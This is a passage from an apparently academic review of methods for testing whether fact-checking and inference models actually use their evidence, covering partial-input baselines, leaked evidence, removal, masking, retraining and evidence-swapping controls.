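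In the cleanest comparison on FEVER, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, with and without the evidence (*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*). It scored 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% from the claim and the evidence, a gain of 27 points. When they left out the "not enough information" claims, the scores were 79.09% and 92.24%, a gain of only 13 points.

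The larger gain may overstate how much the model learned about reading evidence. Thorne and Vlachos paired the "not enough information" claims with randomly sampled sentences, as FEVER's creators did, and RoBERTa may have learned to recognise those sentences. An evidence-only baseline on the same data would show how easy they are to recognise without the claim.

Thorne and Vlachos also report that adding the evidence lowered RoBERTa's score on two datasets of real political claims. The score fell from 46.02% with the claim alone to 44.83% with both texts on MultiFC, and from 28.74% to 20.48% on Liar-Plus. In principle, extra input cannot hurt, because a model can learn to ignore it, but these models did not learn to do so from the training data they had. A higher claim-only score therefore shows that this training procedure gained nothing from the evidence, but does not prove that the evidence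 was worthless.

Schuster and colleagues responded to the FEVER result by building a test set that claim-only models cannot solve. They started with a claim and its evidence, such as the claim that the television network Telemundo broadcasts in English and a passage that says it broadcasts in Spanish. Then they wrote a second claim and passage with the languages exchanged. Combining each claim with each passage gives four pairs in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance.

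On the newly written pairs, the accuracy of a full-input BERT trained on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Schuster and colleagues attribute the fall to bias in the training data. Stored knowledge could also contribute, because many of the new passages are false. For example, a model that has learned that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish may not follow a passage that contradicts this. On a larger release of the test set, Thorne and Vlachos measured 74.8% for BERT and 78.3% for RoBERTa before any corrective training. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that full-input models can follow the evidence fairly often even when trained on a dataset with a strong claim-only baseline.

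### When the evidence alone is enough

Evidence-only baselines are less common, but their results can be more surprising. Hansen and colleagues trained three kinds of model on claims from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes, using the claim alone, the ten search snippets alone, or both. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

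| Input to BERT | PolitiFact (six labels) | Snopes (five labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.292 | 0.313 |

BERT did best on both sites without the claim. The other two models, a random forest and a recurrent network, gained at most half a point on this measure from adding the claim to the evidence. The Snopes results need some caution because 64.3% of its claims are false. Always answering "false" would be more accurate than any of the trained models, the best of which reached 55.6%, although its macro F1 would be only about 0.16. The PolitiFact result is much clearer because the labels there are fairly even.

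Hansen and colleagues concluded that fact-checking models may exploit a signal in the evidence instead of reasoning about the claim. The evidence-only model's performance shows that this signal exists. But the BERT model that received both the claim and the evidence scored 0.292 on PolitiFact, much closer to the claim-only model than to the evidence-only one. It did not make full use of the signal, so the evidence-only baseline describes its behaviour poorly.

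Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, traced much of the signal to leaked evidence, which they define as evidence containing information that did not exist until someone had checked the claim. The claims and snippets come from MultiFC, whose creators searched the web after fact-checkers had published their verdicts. Hansen and colleagues had excluded the website each claim came from, but other fact-checkers often examine the same claim, and other sites repeat fact-checkers' findings. For example, one snippet from a Pinterest page contains the words "Fake news reports that", followed by the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group.

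They searched the snippets of 16,244 false or misleading claims for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases, and found apparent leaks for 69.7% of the claims. They then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims by hand, and found leaked evidence for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the unflagged ones. If these rates hold across the whole collection, about 77% of the claims have leaked evidence.

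To measure the effect of leaks, Glockner and colleagues retrained BERT and scored it separately on claims with and without detected leaks. On PolitiFact, the evidence-only model was right on 59.2% of the claims with leaks and 23.0% of those without. Adding the claim to the input changed these figures only to 59.3% and 25.9%. On Snopes, the gap was smaller (67.6% with leaks and 53.7% without) and partly reflected a different mix of labels. Glockner and colleagues therefore also tested the models on the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, which confirmed the effect on both sites.

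The Haggard snippet also shows that "evidence-only" can be a misleading name. The claim was the search query, so the snippets often repeat it, and a model that reads them may get the claim and the verdict together. This is one reason adding the claim as a separate input can make so little difference.

The snippets contain other clues besides leaks. Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection: Are current models "fact-checking" or "gut-checking"?*, suspected that models pick up an emotional or sensational style. They reduced the texts to nouns, verbs and adjectives and trained BERT on the result. On Snopes, the model with both inputs then scored 0.046 higher in macro F1 than the evidence-only model, but without this preprocessing it scored 0.003 lower. On PolitiFact, no form of preprocessing made the claim useful. Leaked verdicts could explain the difference between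 the two sites, because words such as "hoax" and "false" remain after the preprocessing, and Glockner and colleagues found that leaks had a larger effect on PolitiFact.

Leaked evidence is a flaw in the dataset, but a model that copies a published verdict from a leaked snippet relies completely on its evidence. Changing the snippet would change the model's output, so the model could do well on a test of reliance. It would still fail in actual use, because the first people to check a claim have no published verdict to copy.

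### Evidence from after the claim

Removing fact-checkers' articles still leaves other pages published after the claim. In April 2020, for example, Facebook deleted posts claiming that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. It allowed them again in May 2021, when the hypothesis had begun to receive serious attention. A system that checks the 2020 claim using pages from 2021 has information that nobody had when the claim was made.

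Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured this effect on AVeriTeC after filtering out fact-checking sites. They estimated when each page of evidence first appeared and made two evidence sets, one with all the pages and one with only those they could date to before the claim. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open language model, for verdicts on 2,513 claims. It was right on 78.2% with the earlier pages and 84.4% with all of them, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding.

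Hindsight accounts for only part of the gain. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no page that they could date to before the claim, so the model had no evidence in the restricted version. Accuracy on these claims rose by 9.0 points when the excluded pages were restored. It rose by 3.1 points on the other claims, where the model had some evidence in both versions. Even the 3.1 points is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the restricted version also lacks pages with no known date. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, accuracy differed by only 0.05 points between the two versions, since very little of the evidence came from after the claims.

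Lu and Setiawan also trained small classifiers on the internal states of the same Qwen model, but evidence did not seem to help the classifiers. On AVeriTeC, the widest one had a macro F1 of 0.626 with the claim alone and 0.607 with the claim and the early evidence. The prompted model's accuracy rose from 75.3% with no evidence to 78.2% with the early evidence. One possible reason for the difference is that the classifiers worked from a summary that compressed 5,120 numbers per example into 16, which may have lost the relation between claim and evidence. Whether evidence appears to help can therefore depend on how the model receives it.

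### Why a failed baseline proves little

A baseline near chance does not show that a dataset has no artifacts. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) warn against this inference in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of methods like this one, and Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show how it can fail.

The simpler dataset contains three copies of every SNLI example, each with a different label, and replaces the premise with that label ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"). The three copies have the same hypothesis, so no hypothesis-only model can do better than chance, while a full-input model can reach 100% accuracy by copying the premise. A premise-only baseline would reveal this artifact.

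The other dataset defeats both baselines. Feng and colleagues put one of three code words (A, C or E) in the premise and one of three others (B, D or F) in the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
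| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither word helps predict the label without the other. This is the synergy of World 3 with three values instead of two. In the extreme version, the nine combinations are the whole dataset. Both baselines then score a third, and a full-input model can score 100% by memorising the table, which uses both channels but doesn't resemble inference.

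Real datasets contain milder forms of such patterns. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.10% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. The full input gave 88.28%. In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis says that he is crying. Given the hypothesis and only the word "camera" from the premise, the model correctly answered "contradiction". Similar training examples have premises in which children smile at cameras and hypotheses in which they cry, and these are labeled as contradictions.

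Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the extra word looks useless to people. But it could be weak but real evidence, since people tend to smile at cameras. Either way, one noun supplied about a quarter of the 18 points that the whole premise adds. So when a full-input model beats its case-only baseline, some of the gain may come from loose associations between words in the two texts.

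Dataset makers who use baselines as a filter face the same problem. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues point out that BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. The filter had removed only the patterns that those classifiers could find.

Researchers still infer from a failed baseline that a task requires the full input. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 77% to 88% for two Gemma language models given both sentences, and 21% to 29% given the hypothesis alone. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. The second conclusion does not follow, because a pattern like the code words would give the same result.

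A model can learn a dataset's wording patterns only by training on its hypotheses. A model that is just given a prompt without the premise may reasonably answer "neutral" almost every time. With three equally common labels, always giving the same answer yields a macro F1 of about 17%, so scores below the 33.3% of random guessing are unsurprising and provide little information about the hypotheses.

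### Retraining with masked or shuffled evidence

Baselines usually delete a channel, which also shortens the input and changes its format. A variant keeps the format and destroys only the channel's content. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) applied this variant to a question-answering system that drafts an answer from stored knowledge, then retrieves five passages and can use them to revise the draft. Because revision sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, a classifier reads the question, the draft and the passages and decides whether to revise. The question and the draft are the case, and the passages are the evidence.

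The researchers retrained this classifier on altered inputs, making the same change to the training, development and test data. To mask the evidence, they replaced every token of it with the same neutral token, so that the prompt kept its length. To shuffle it, they gave each question the passages retrieved for another question from the same dataset. They also tried removing the draft. The table shows each classifier's accuracy gain in percentage points over a system that always revises, on 25,870 test questions. The figures are means and standard deviations over three training runs.

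| Input to the retrained classifier | Dense retrieval | Keyword search | Keyword search with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.26 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.22 | 1.10 ± 0.10 |
| Draft removed | 0.64 ± 0.19 | 0.69 ± 0.49 | 0.56 ± 0.17 |
| Evidence shuffled | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.05 |
| Evidence masked | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.20 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |

Without the right passages, the classifier loses 79% to 86% of its gain. The gains are small, but the losses of about 0.9 to 1.1 points are well above the 0.43 points by which two runs of the unaltered classifier can differ. Shuffled passages help hardly more than masked ones, so real text in the prompt adds little unless it belongs to the question.

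As with swapping in the toy worlds, the loss could also occur if the passages revealed the outcome by themselves, so it does not show that the classifier combines them with the question. Only a run with the passages alone could distinguish the two explanations.

Shuffling the passages in both training and test also differs from the swapped-evidence control, in which the model trains on the right passages and gets the wrong ones only in the test. Training on shuffled passages encourages a model to ignore them and rely on the question and the draft. Its score estimates how well this kind of classifier can do without the right evidence, and unfamiliar input can't have lowered that score. Changing the input only at test time can't provide this estimate, because a drop could mean either that the evidence was necessary or that the model had learned to depend on it when the case alone would have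 sufficed.

Retraining has the opposite limitation. Subtracting the claim-only model's accuracy from the full-input model's estimates how much a model could gain from using the evidence, but it doesn't show how a given full-input model reaches its answers. Conditional usable information is based on the same subtraction. On FEVER, a claim-only RoBERTa is right 61.5% of the time, so the evidence can add at most 38.5 points, and the full-input RoBERTa gained 27.4 of them. If the claim-only score is close to the best possible without evidence, the full-input model must have used the evidence to make that gain. The other 61.5 points could come from the wording of the claims, the passages, or both, so a high claim-only score doesn't show that the full-input model ignores its evidence.

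## Removing the evidence from an unchanged model

The removed-evidence control tests the full-input model itself by running it once with the passages and once without them. The control requires no training, so it also works for models available only through an online interface. Unlike the models in the toy worlds, a real model always gives some output when its evidence is missing, but it can be hard to tell what caused that output.

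### Ways to take the evidence away

A typical fact-checker's prompt contains an instruction, a claim and a block of evidence. There are at least four ways to remove the evidence, and each also changes something else.

| Form of removal | What the model gets with the Shakira claim | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the block | The instruction and the claim | The prompt is shorter, and an instruction to use the evidence now refers to nothing |
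| Leave an empty slot | The claim, then the heading "Evidence" with nothing under it | The prompt is shorter, and the gap may look like an error or a failed search |
| State that there is none | The claim and the sentence "No evidence was found" | The model has new information, which may lead it to abstain or to guess |
| Mask every token | The claim and a row of neutral tokens as long as the passage | The length stays the same, but the model may never have met such a row |

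The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how well a model does without the evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions about pictures but left out the pictures. One version of the prompt did not mention that they were missing, and the other acknowledged it and asked for the best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of academic questions in 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 subjects when the prompt did not mention the missing pictures, worse in five and equally well in two.

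Models that aren't warned that an image is missing often answer as if it were there. Asadi and colleagues also wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and the leading models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in evaluations, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

The result also depends on whether the model may abstain. A model that has to choose between "supported" and "refuted" must guess when the evidence is removed, and some guesses will be right. The same model can score close to zero on the same claims if it may answer "not enough information", even though the information stored in its weights is the same.

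In a larger system, an abstention may come from fixed rules rather than from the model. The fact-checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* applies such rules after a language model has judged the claim. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stands only if the model also marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". One FEVER claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict, and the program replaced that with "not enough information". In one test, the system wrongly gave this label to 34 claims, 33 of which had complete evidence. The model had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the rules had overturned its verdict on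 the other 18.

If an experimenter removed all the passages from this system, no "supported" or "refuted" verdict could satisfy the rule. The system would answer "not enough information" to every claim, even if its language model decided everything from memory. The control therefore has to use the model's verdicts before any rules change them.

Conversely, a model can keep answering after it loses its evidence. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested a language model on computer-generated clinical notes. In the notes that only implied the answer, silently removing the evidence did not make the model answer less often. But its accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 38.4%, barely above the 35.4% it could have got by always choosing the most common label. Measuring only how often the model answered would have made the evidence seem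 irrelevant.

Masking can also be done in several ways. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing individual tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

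Performance dropped least when a mask symbol replaced the tokens or when a setting stopped the model from attending to them. BERT may cope with mask symbols because its original training text contained them. Setting the tokens' internal vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask symbol. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

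### Lost content or unfamiliar input

These differences illustrate the main objection to removal. A prompt with no evidence may be unlike anything the model was trained on, so the verdict may change mainly because of the strange format rather than the lost content. Elazar and colleagues call removal the naive solution and reject it as a measure of attentiveness because it cannot separate these two causes.

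*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much unfamiliar input can reduce a model's accuracy. The researchers used an image classifier that was right on 76.7% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information a classifier needs. About 63 of the 76 points that the unchanged classifier lost were due to its never having learned from such images.

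Hooker and colleagues turned this into remove-and-retrain, a procedure for testing methods that rank pixels by their importance to a classifier. The experimenter removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains the classifier and measures how much accuracy it loses. The same approach can be used for text. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, for instance, masked the passages in both the training and test data, so the classifier was already familiar with the masks when it was tested.

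Retraining means testing a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the result is still meaningful. If accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the inputs were either useless or redundant. Redundancy is a serious problem for testing whether the original model relied on the evidence. When the evidence is redundant, as in World 1, retraining without it may not reduce accuracy, even if the original model used nothing but the evidence.

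An example from Hooker and colleagues shows what retraining can miss. They generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained signal about the label. When they deleted the other twelve first, an unchanged linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the deletions reached the four informative features. They count this as a success for retraining because the twelve features seem irrelevant. But in the formula for the data, all 16 features share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the twelve to cancel that noise in the other four. The unchanged model probably relied on the twelve for this. The retrained models could cancel the noise with the features they had left, so their accuracy did not reveal that reliance.

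Retraining may also bring in distortions of its own. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in its scores.

Hase and colleagues disagree with the usual form of the objection. For a single trained model, they argue, the cause of a changed prediction is clear, because the experimenter replaced part of the input and the prediction changed. They also argue that asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model. They worry instead about the problem seen in the toy worlds, that the model never learned from its training data what a blank means. As a result, they say, its response depends on accidents such as its random initial weights.

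Their remedy is to train the model on reduced inputs as well. For every training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This raised BERT's accuracy on reduced SNLI inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods. It lowered accuracy on unreduced inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The developer can then test the same model they will deploy, but the labels of the added examples affect what the test measures. If a fact-checker is also trained on claims that have no evidence but keep their original labels, it learns to guess the verdict from the claim alone. Its accuracy without evidence then estimates how predictable the verdicts are from the claims, much like a case-only baseline. The test doesn't show how the model uses passages when it has them.

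### When the answer stays the same

Removing the evidence often changes a large language model's accuracy very little. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) measured this for five open models on three datasets. The models classified each claim as "supported" or "refuted", first from the claim alone and then with the dataset's evidence. The table gives both accuracies in percent.

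| Model | HOVER | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 → 61 | 62 → 76 | 72 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 → 63 | 62 → 82 | 75 → 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 → 63 | 61 → 81 | 79 → 83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 → 65 | 64 → 82 | 82 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 → 63 | 62 → 82 | 83 → 84 |

Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the models can settle many claims from stored knowledge. The apparent best evidence for this, the ClimateFEVER scores, is limited because the paper's precision and recall figures imply that roughly 70% of those claims have the same label. A program that always gave that label would do about as well as Llama-3.1-8B without evidence. The larger models beat it by about ten points.

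On FEVEROUS, where the two labels are equally common, the lack of evidence seems to have pushed Llama-3.1-70B towards answering "refuted". It correctly labelled 91% of the refuted claims but only 34% of the supported ones, so it must have answered "refuted" nearly four times out of five. It may have treated missing evidence as a reason to reject a claim, in which case its 62% accuracy would reflect this habit as well as its knowledge.

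Accuracy can also stay similar when the evidence changes many verdicts. Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 17% of the ClimateFEVER claims without evidence and on 16% with it. The evidence changed about 1% of its verdicts if the model got nearly the same claims wrong both times, and 33% if it got entirely different claims wrong.

Even if removing the evidence changed none of the verdicts, the model might still have read it. The model may use the passage when it has one and its stored knowledge when it does not, like the evidence reader in World 1 that falls back on the case when the field is blank.

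Asadi and colleagues overlook this possibility when they write that systems whose outputs do not meaningfully shift without an image are "by definition" not grounding their reasoning in it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) more carefully notes that the output alone cannot show whether a model ignored an image that was present, and treats the comparison with and without the image only as a proxy.

Asadi and colleagues also report that leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. Some of this accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, and therefore kept 71% of its accuracy. But each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy above that level.

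Some researchers want models to verify claims from stored knowledge, which avoids the cost and errors of a search. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a separate task, in which a system estimates from the claim alone how likely it is to be true. The paper compares 18 methods on nine datasets and finds that those using a language model's internal representations often did better than those using the probabilities of its output words. A model may therefore store more information about a claim than its answers show, so a poor score without evidence does not prove that stored knowledge played no part in its verdicts.

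The ambiguity would largely disappear for a model with no stored facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. One with three billion parameters scored 3.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for a counterpart trained on ordinary text. If such a model gave correct verdicts without evidence, it would probably be because of the wording of the claims or an uneven mix of labels. But this, too, is a different model from the ones most people use.

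### Deleting the sentences that a model cites

Removing all the evidence makes for an odd prompt. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, remove only the part that the model itself names as its reason, so the rest still looks like an ordinary document. Their test is called Fact-Ablated Evaluation and works as follows:

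1. The model gets a claim and a document with numbered sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. The experimenter deletes the cited sentences.
3. The model judges the claim again from the remaining text and cites new sentences.
4. The experimenter repeats steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds of deletion.

The test includes only claims whose original label is "supported" or "refuted". If a model's verdict depends on the sentences it cites, and nothing else in the document settles the claim, the model should switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion. The scoring keeps the original labels, so this switch counts as an error, and a fall in accuracy is the desired result. With a₀ for the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ for the accuracy after the first round, immediate sensitivity is:

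IS = 1 − a₁/a₀

A model that drops from 80% to 40% has an IS of 0.5, which Deng and colleagues write as 50. They calculate the same quantity after the fourth round, 1 − a₄/a₀, and call it end-state retention, although a higher value means that the model retained fewer of its correct verdicts. These are the results on FEVER for models without special training:

| Model | Accuracy before deletion | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention |
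|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.9% | 60.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2 | 98.3 |

After the first deletion, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the original label for about 47% of the claims. Verdicts that changed nearly always switched to "not enough information" and rarely flipped between "supported" and "refuted". GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy before the deletions but the second-lowest sensitivity to them, so accuracy was a poor predictor of how these models would respond. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current models may behave differently.

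Deng and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence, but the results of later rounds cast doubt on this. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was right on about 20% of the claims after the first deletion but on only 1% after the fourth. Deleting sentences from a document doesn't change a model's stored knowledge, so the correct verdicts lost between those rounds cannot have depended on stored knowledge alone. Most of them probably depended on text that remained after the first deletion. The case for stored knowledge is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B, which still gave the original label for about 27% of the claims after four rounds.

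A model can also be right to keep its verdict after evidence is removed. FEVER's annotators had to find enough evidence for each claim, but they did not have to mark every sentence that supports it. One of the claims is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Suppose the experimenter deletes the sentence that states this, but the article still mentions the band's early days in London and its place in British rock. A model that still answered "supported" would be reading the document well, but its answer would count against it in the test.

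Models may also cite too little. Llama-3.1-8B cited only 69% of the sentences annotators had marked as evidence, so the first deletion often left some in place. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence and incomplete annotations make it hard to tell whether a model used the evidence or relied on recall. Before counting an unchanged verdict as a failure, someone would have to check that the remaining text no longer settles the claim.

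They also looked for stored knowledge inside the model. They recorded Llama's internal state just before each answer and compared it with the state recorded when Llama was asked to judge the claim from general knowledge, with no document. On three of the four datasets, the deletions moved the state further and further toward the no-document state. This fits their explanation, but each deletion also makes the prompt shorter and more like one without a document, which could cause the same movement.

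A model's sensitivity to losing its evidence can also depend on which labels it has learned to give. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way on FEVER claims with their evidence. Its accuracy rose to 96.2%, but its immediate sensitivity fell to 10.8, which could suggest that it hardly used the evidence. However, they had excluded all claims labelled "not enough information", so the model never saw an example in which abstaining was right. It may have kept choosing between the other two labels without evidence because it had been trained only on those. Their training method, REAL, adds examples in which abstaining is right.

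### Reward models without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, also applied removal to reward models for mathematics, which score the answers of other models. Here the case is a written solution, and the question it should answer serves as the evidence. A language model wrote several solutions to each question, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of questions.

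| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, choosing from 16 solutions | Llama-3.1-8B, choosing from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

They conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. The results would seem to support this if they had only deleted the question. The Llama reward model improves the result by 10.4 points, and still improves it by 7.4 points when it chooses without the question.

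Deleting the question does little harm, but replacing it with one from another problem removes the whole improvement. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same choices whichever question it received, so this one must use it. Deletion probably does so little harm because a written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and aim, so the reward model can do without the original. The Skywork model is less informative because it adds only 2.1 points, so it has little improvement to lose under any condition.

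## Swapping evidence between examples

Swapping in a passage from another example keeps the prompt in its usual form, so a changed verdict is less likely to be a reaction to the unusual gap that removal leaves. But the new passage has its own content, so the result depends on which passage the experimenter picks and which label counts as correct after the swap.

### The procedure

For a fact-checker and a set of labelled claims, the control works as follows:

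1. Run the model on every claim with its own passage and record the verdicts.
2. For each claim, draw a donor from the same test set. Leave out the claim itself and any other claim that has the same passage.
3. Put the donor's passage in place of the original. Keep the claim, the instructions and the recorded label.
4. Run the model again with the same settings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new donors and average the results.

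The exclusion in step 2 matters for datasets such as SNLI, where several hypotheses share a premise and a random draw could otherwise give a hypothesis its own premise back. Repeating the draw helps because the evidence from any single donor might happen to support or refute the claim.

A new verdict can be scored by whether it differs from the model's original verdict, whether it matches the original label, or whether it matches the label that fits the new pair. Suppose the model answers "refuted" to the claim that Shakira is Canadian when it has the sentence on the refused citizenship, and "not enough information" when it has the sentence on Los Angeles County. The second verdict counts towards reliance because it differs from the first, and it is wrong by the original label but right by the new one. Studies use all three scores, so the same behaviour can score high in one paper and low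 in another.

### Choosing the donor

The choice of donor determines what a model must detect to change its verdict. The last passage in this table is invented.

| Donor | Example for the claim that Shakira is Canadian | Correct label after the swap | What the swap tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Los Angeles County is the most populous in the USA | Not enough information | Whether the model notices that the passage is about something else |
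| Same topic | Shakira is a Colombian singer | Not enough information | Whether the model checks that the passage settles the claim |
| Same label | A passage that refutes a claim about someone else | Usually not enough information | Whether the verdict follows wording that is typical of the label |
| Opposite finding | Shakira holds a Canadian passport | Supported | Whether the verdict follows what the passage states |

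The test is easiest when the swapped-in passage comes from a random donor, because the model can reject the passage on topic alone, for example by checking whether it shares any names with the claim. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own test, which uses random donors. A model that only measures word overlap could score almost perfectly on it, because randomly paired texts seldom share many words.

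Using donors from the same topic removes that shortcut, and the effect can be large. *They Are Not the Same* (2026) tests models that search a conversation for the remarks that explain a speaker's emotion. It compares remarks that give real context for the emotion with unrelated ones matched on distance, length, shared words, type of dialogue and other features. With two possible labels, the models gave the real context a probability only about 0.02 higher than the matched remarks, and with three labels the gap was 0.04 to 0.05. The models could still tell the two apart, but the matching had removed most of what usually distinguishes them.

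Selecting donors by label is most useful for comparing same-label swaps with different-label swaps. A model that relies only on words like "denied" will tend to keep its verdict when the donor has the same label as the original example and change it when the labels differ. If verdicts change equally often in both cases, the model is probably not relying on such cues.

Swapping in evidence from an example with the opposite finding comes closest to testing whether the model reads the passage, but few datasets contain such examples. Schuster and colleagues had to write theirs by hand. A model that still answers "refuted" when the new evidence supports the claim may have ignored that evidence, or it may have read it and disbelieved it because of its stored knowledge.

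### What score to expect after a swap

It is tempting to compare accuracy after a swap with random guessing, but that is often the wrong comparison. Let *p_k* be the share of label *k* in the test set, and *q_k* its share among the model's verdicts after the swap. If the donors are random and the new verdicts have no connection with the original labels, the expected accuracy against the original labels is:

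expected accuracy = Σ *p_k* *q_k*

Suppose a model gives whatever label the donor's passage suggests. Its verdicts then have the same mix as the labels, so *q_k* = *p_k* and the expected accuracy is Σ *p_k*². With two labels in a 70/30 mix, this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. Someone who expected 50% might mistake the extra eight points for skill that the model kept without the original evidence.

A model that always retreats to the default label instead scores that label's share. These are the expected scores for several label mixes:

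| Label mix | Repeats the donor's label | Always gives the default label |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal labels | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 70/30, default label is the rarer one | 58% | 30% |
| 70/30, default label is the commoner one | 58% | 70% |
| FEVER training set | 40.5% | 24.5% |

Two models with perfect accuracy on the original pairs can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy after the swap. On the 70/30 mix, when the default label is the rarer one, the copying model loses 42 points and the retreating model loses 70, even though only the retreating model behaves correctly. When the default label is the more common one, the retreating model loses only 30 points. Comparing drops between datasets means little unless their label mixes are known.

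The formula also provides a benchmark, because the experimenter can count *q_k* from the model's own verdicts. If accuracy is clearly above Σ *p_k* *q_k*, the verdicts still correlate with the original labels after the swap. With random donors, that correlation must come from the claim's wording or from the model's stored knowledge about the claim.

Selecting donors by label also changes the floor, because the copying model scores 100% if every donor has the original label and 0% if none does.

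### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Elazar and colleagues' Counterfactual Attentiveness Test avoids relying on original labels by measuring how often the model's prediction changes after a swap. It draws five random donors for each item and includes only items that the model first gave a non-default label. A model that answered "neutral" before the swap should usually answer "neutral" afterwards too, so an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

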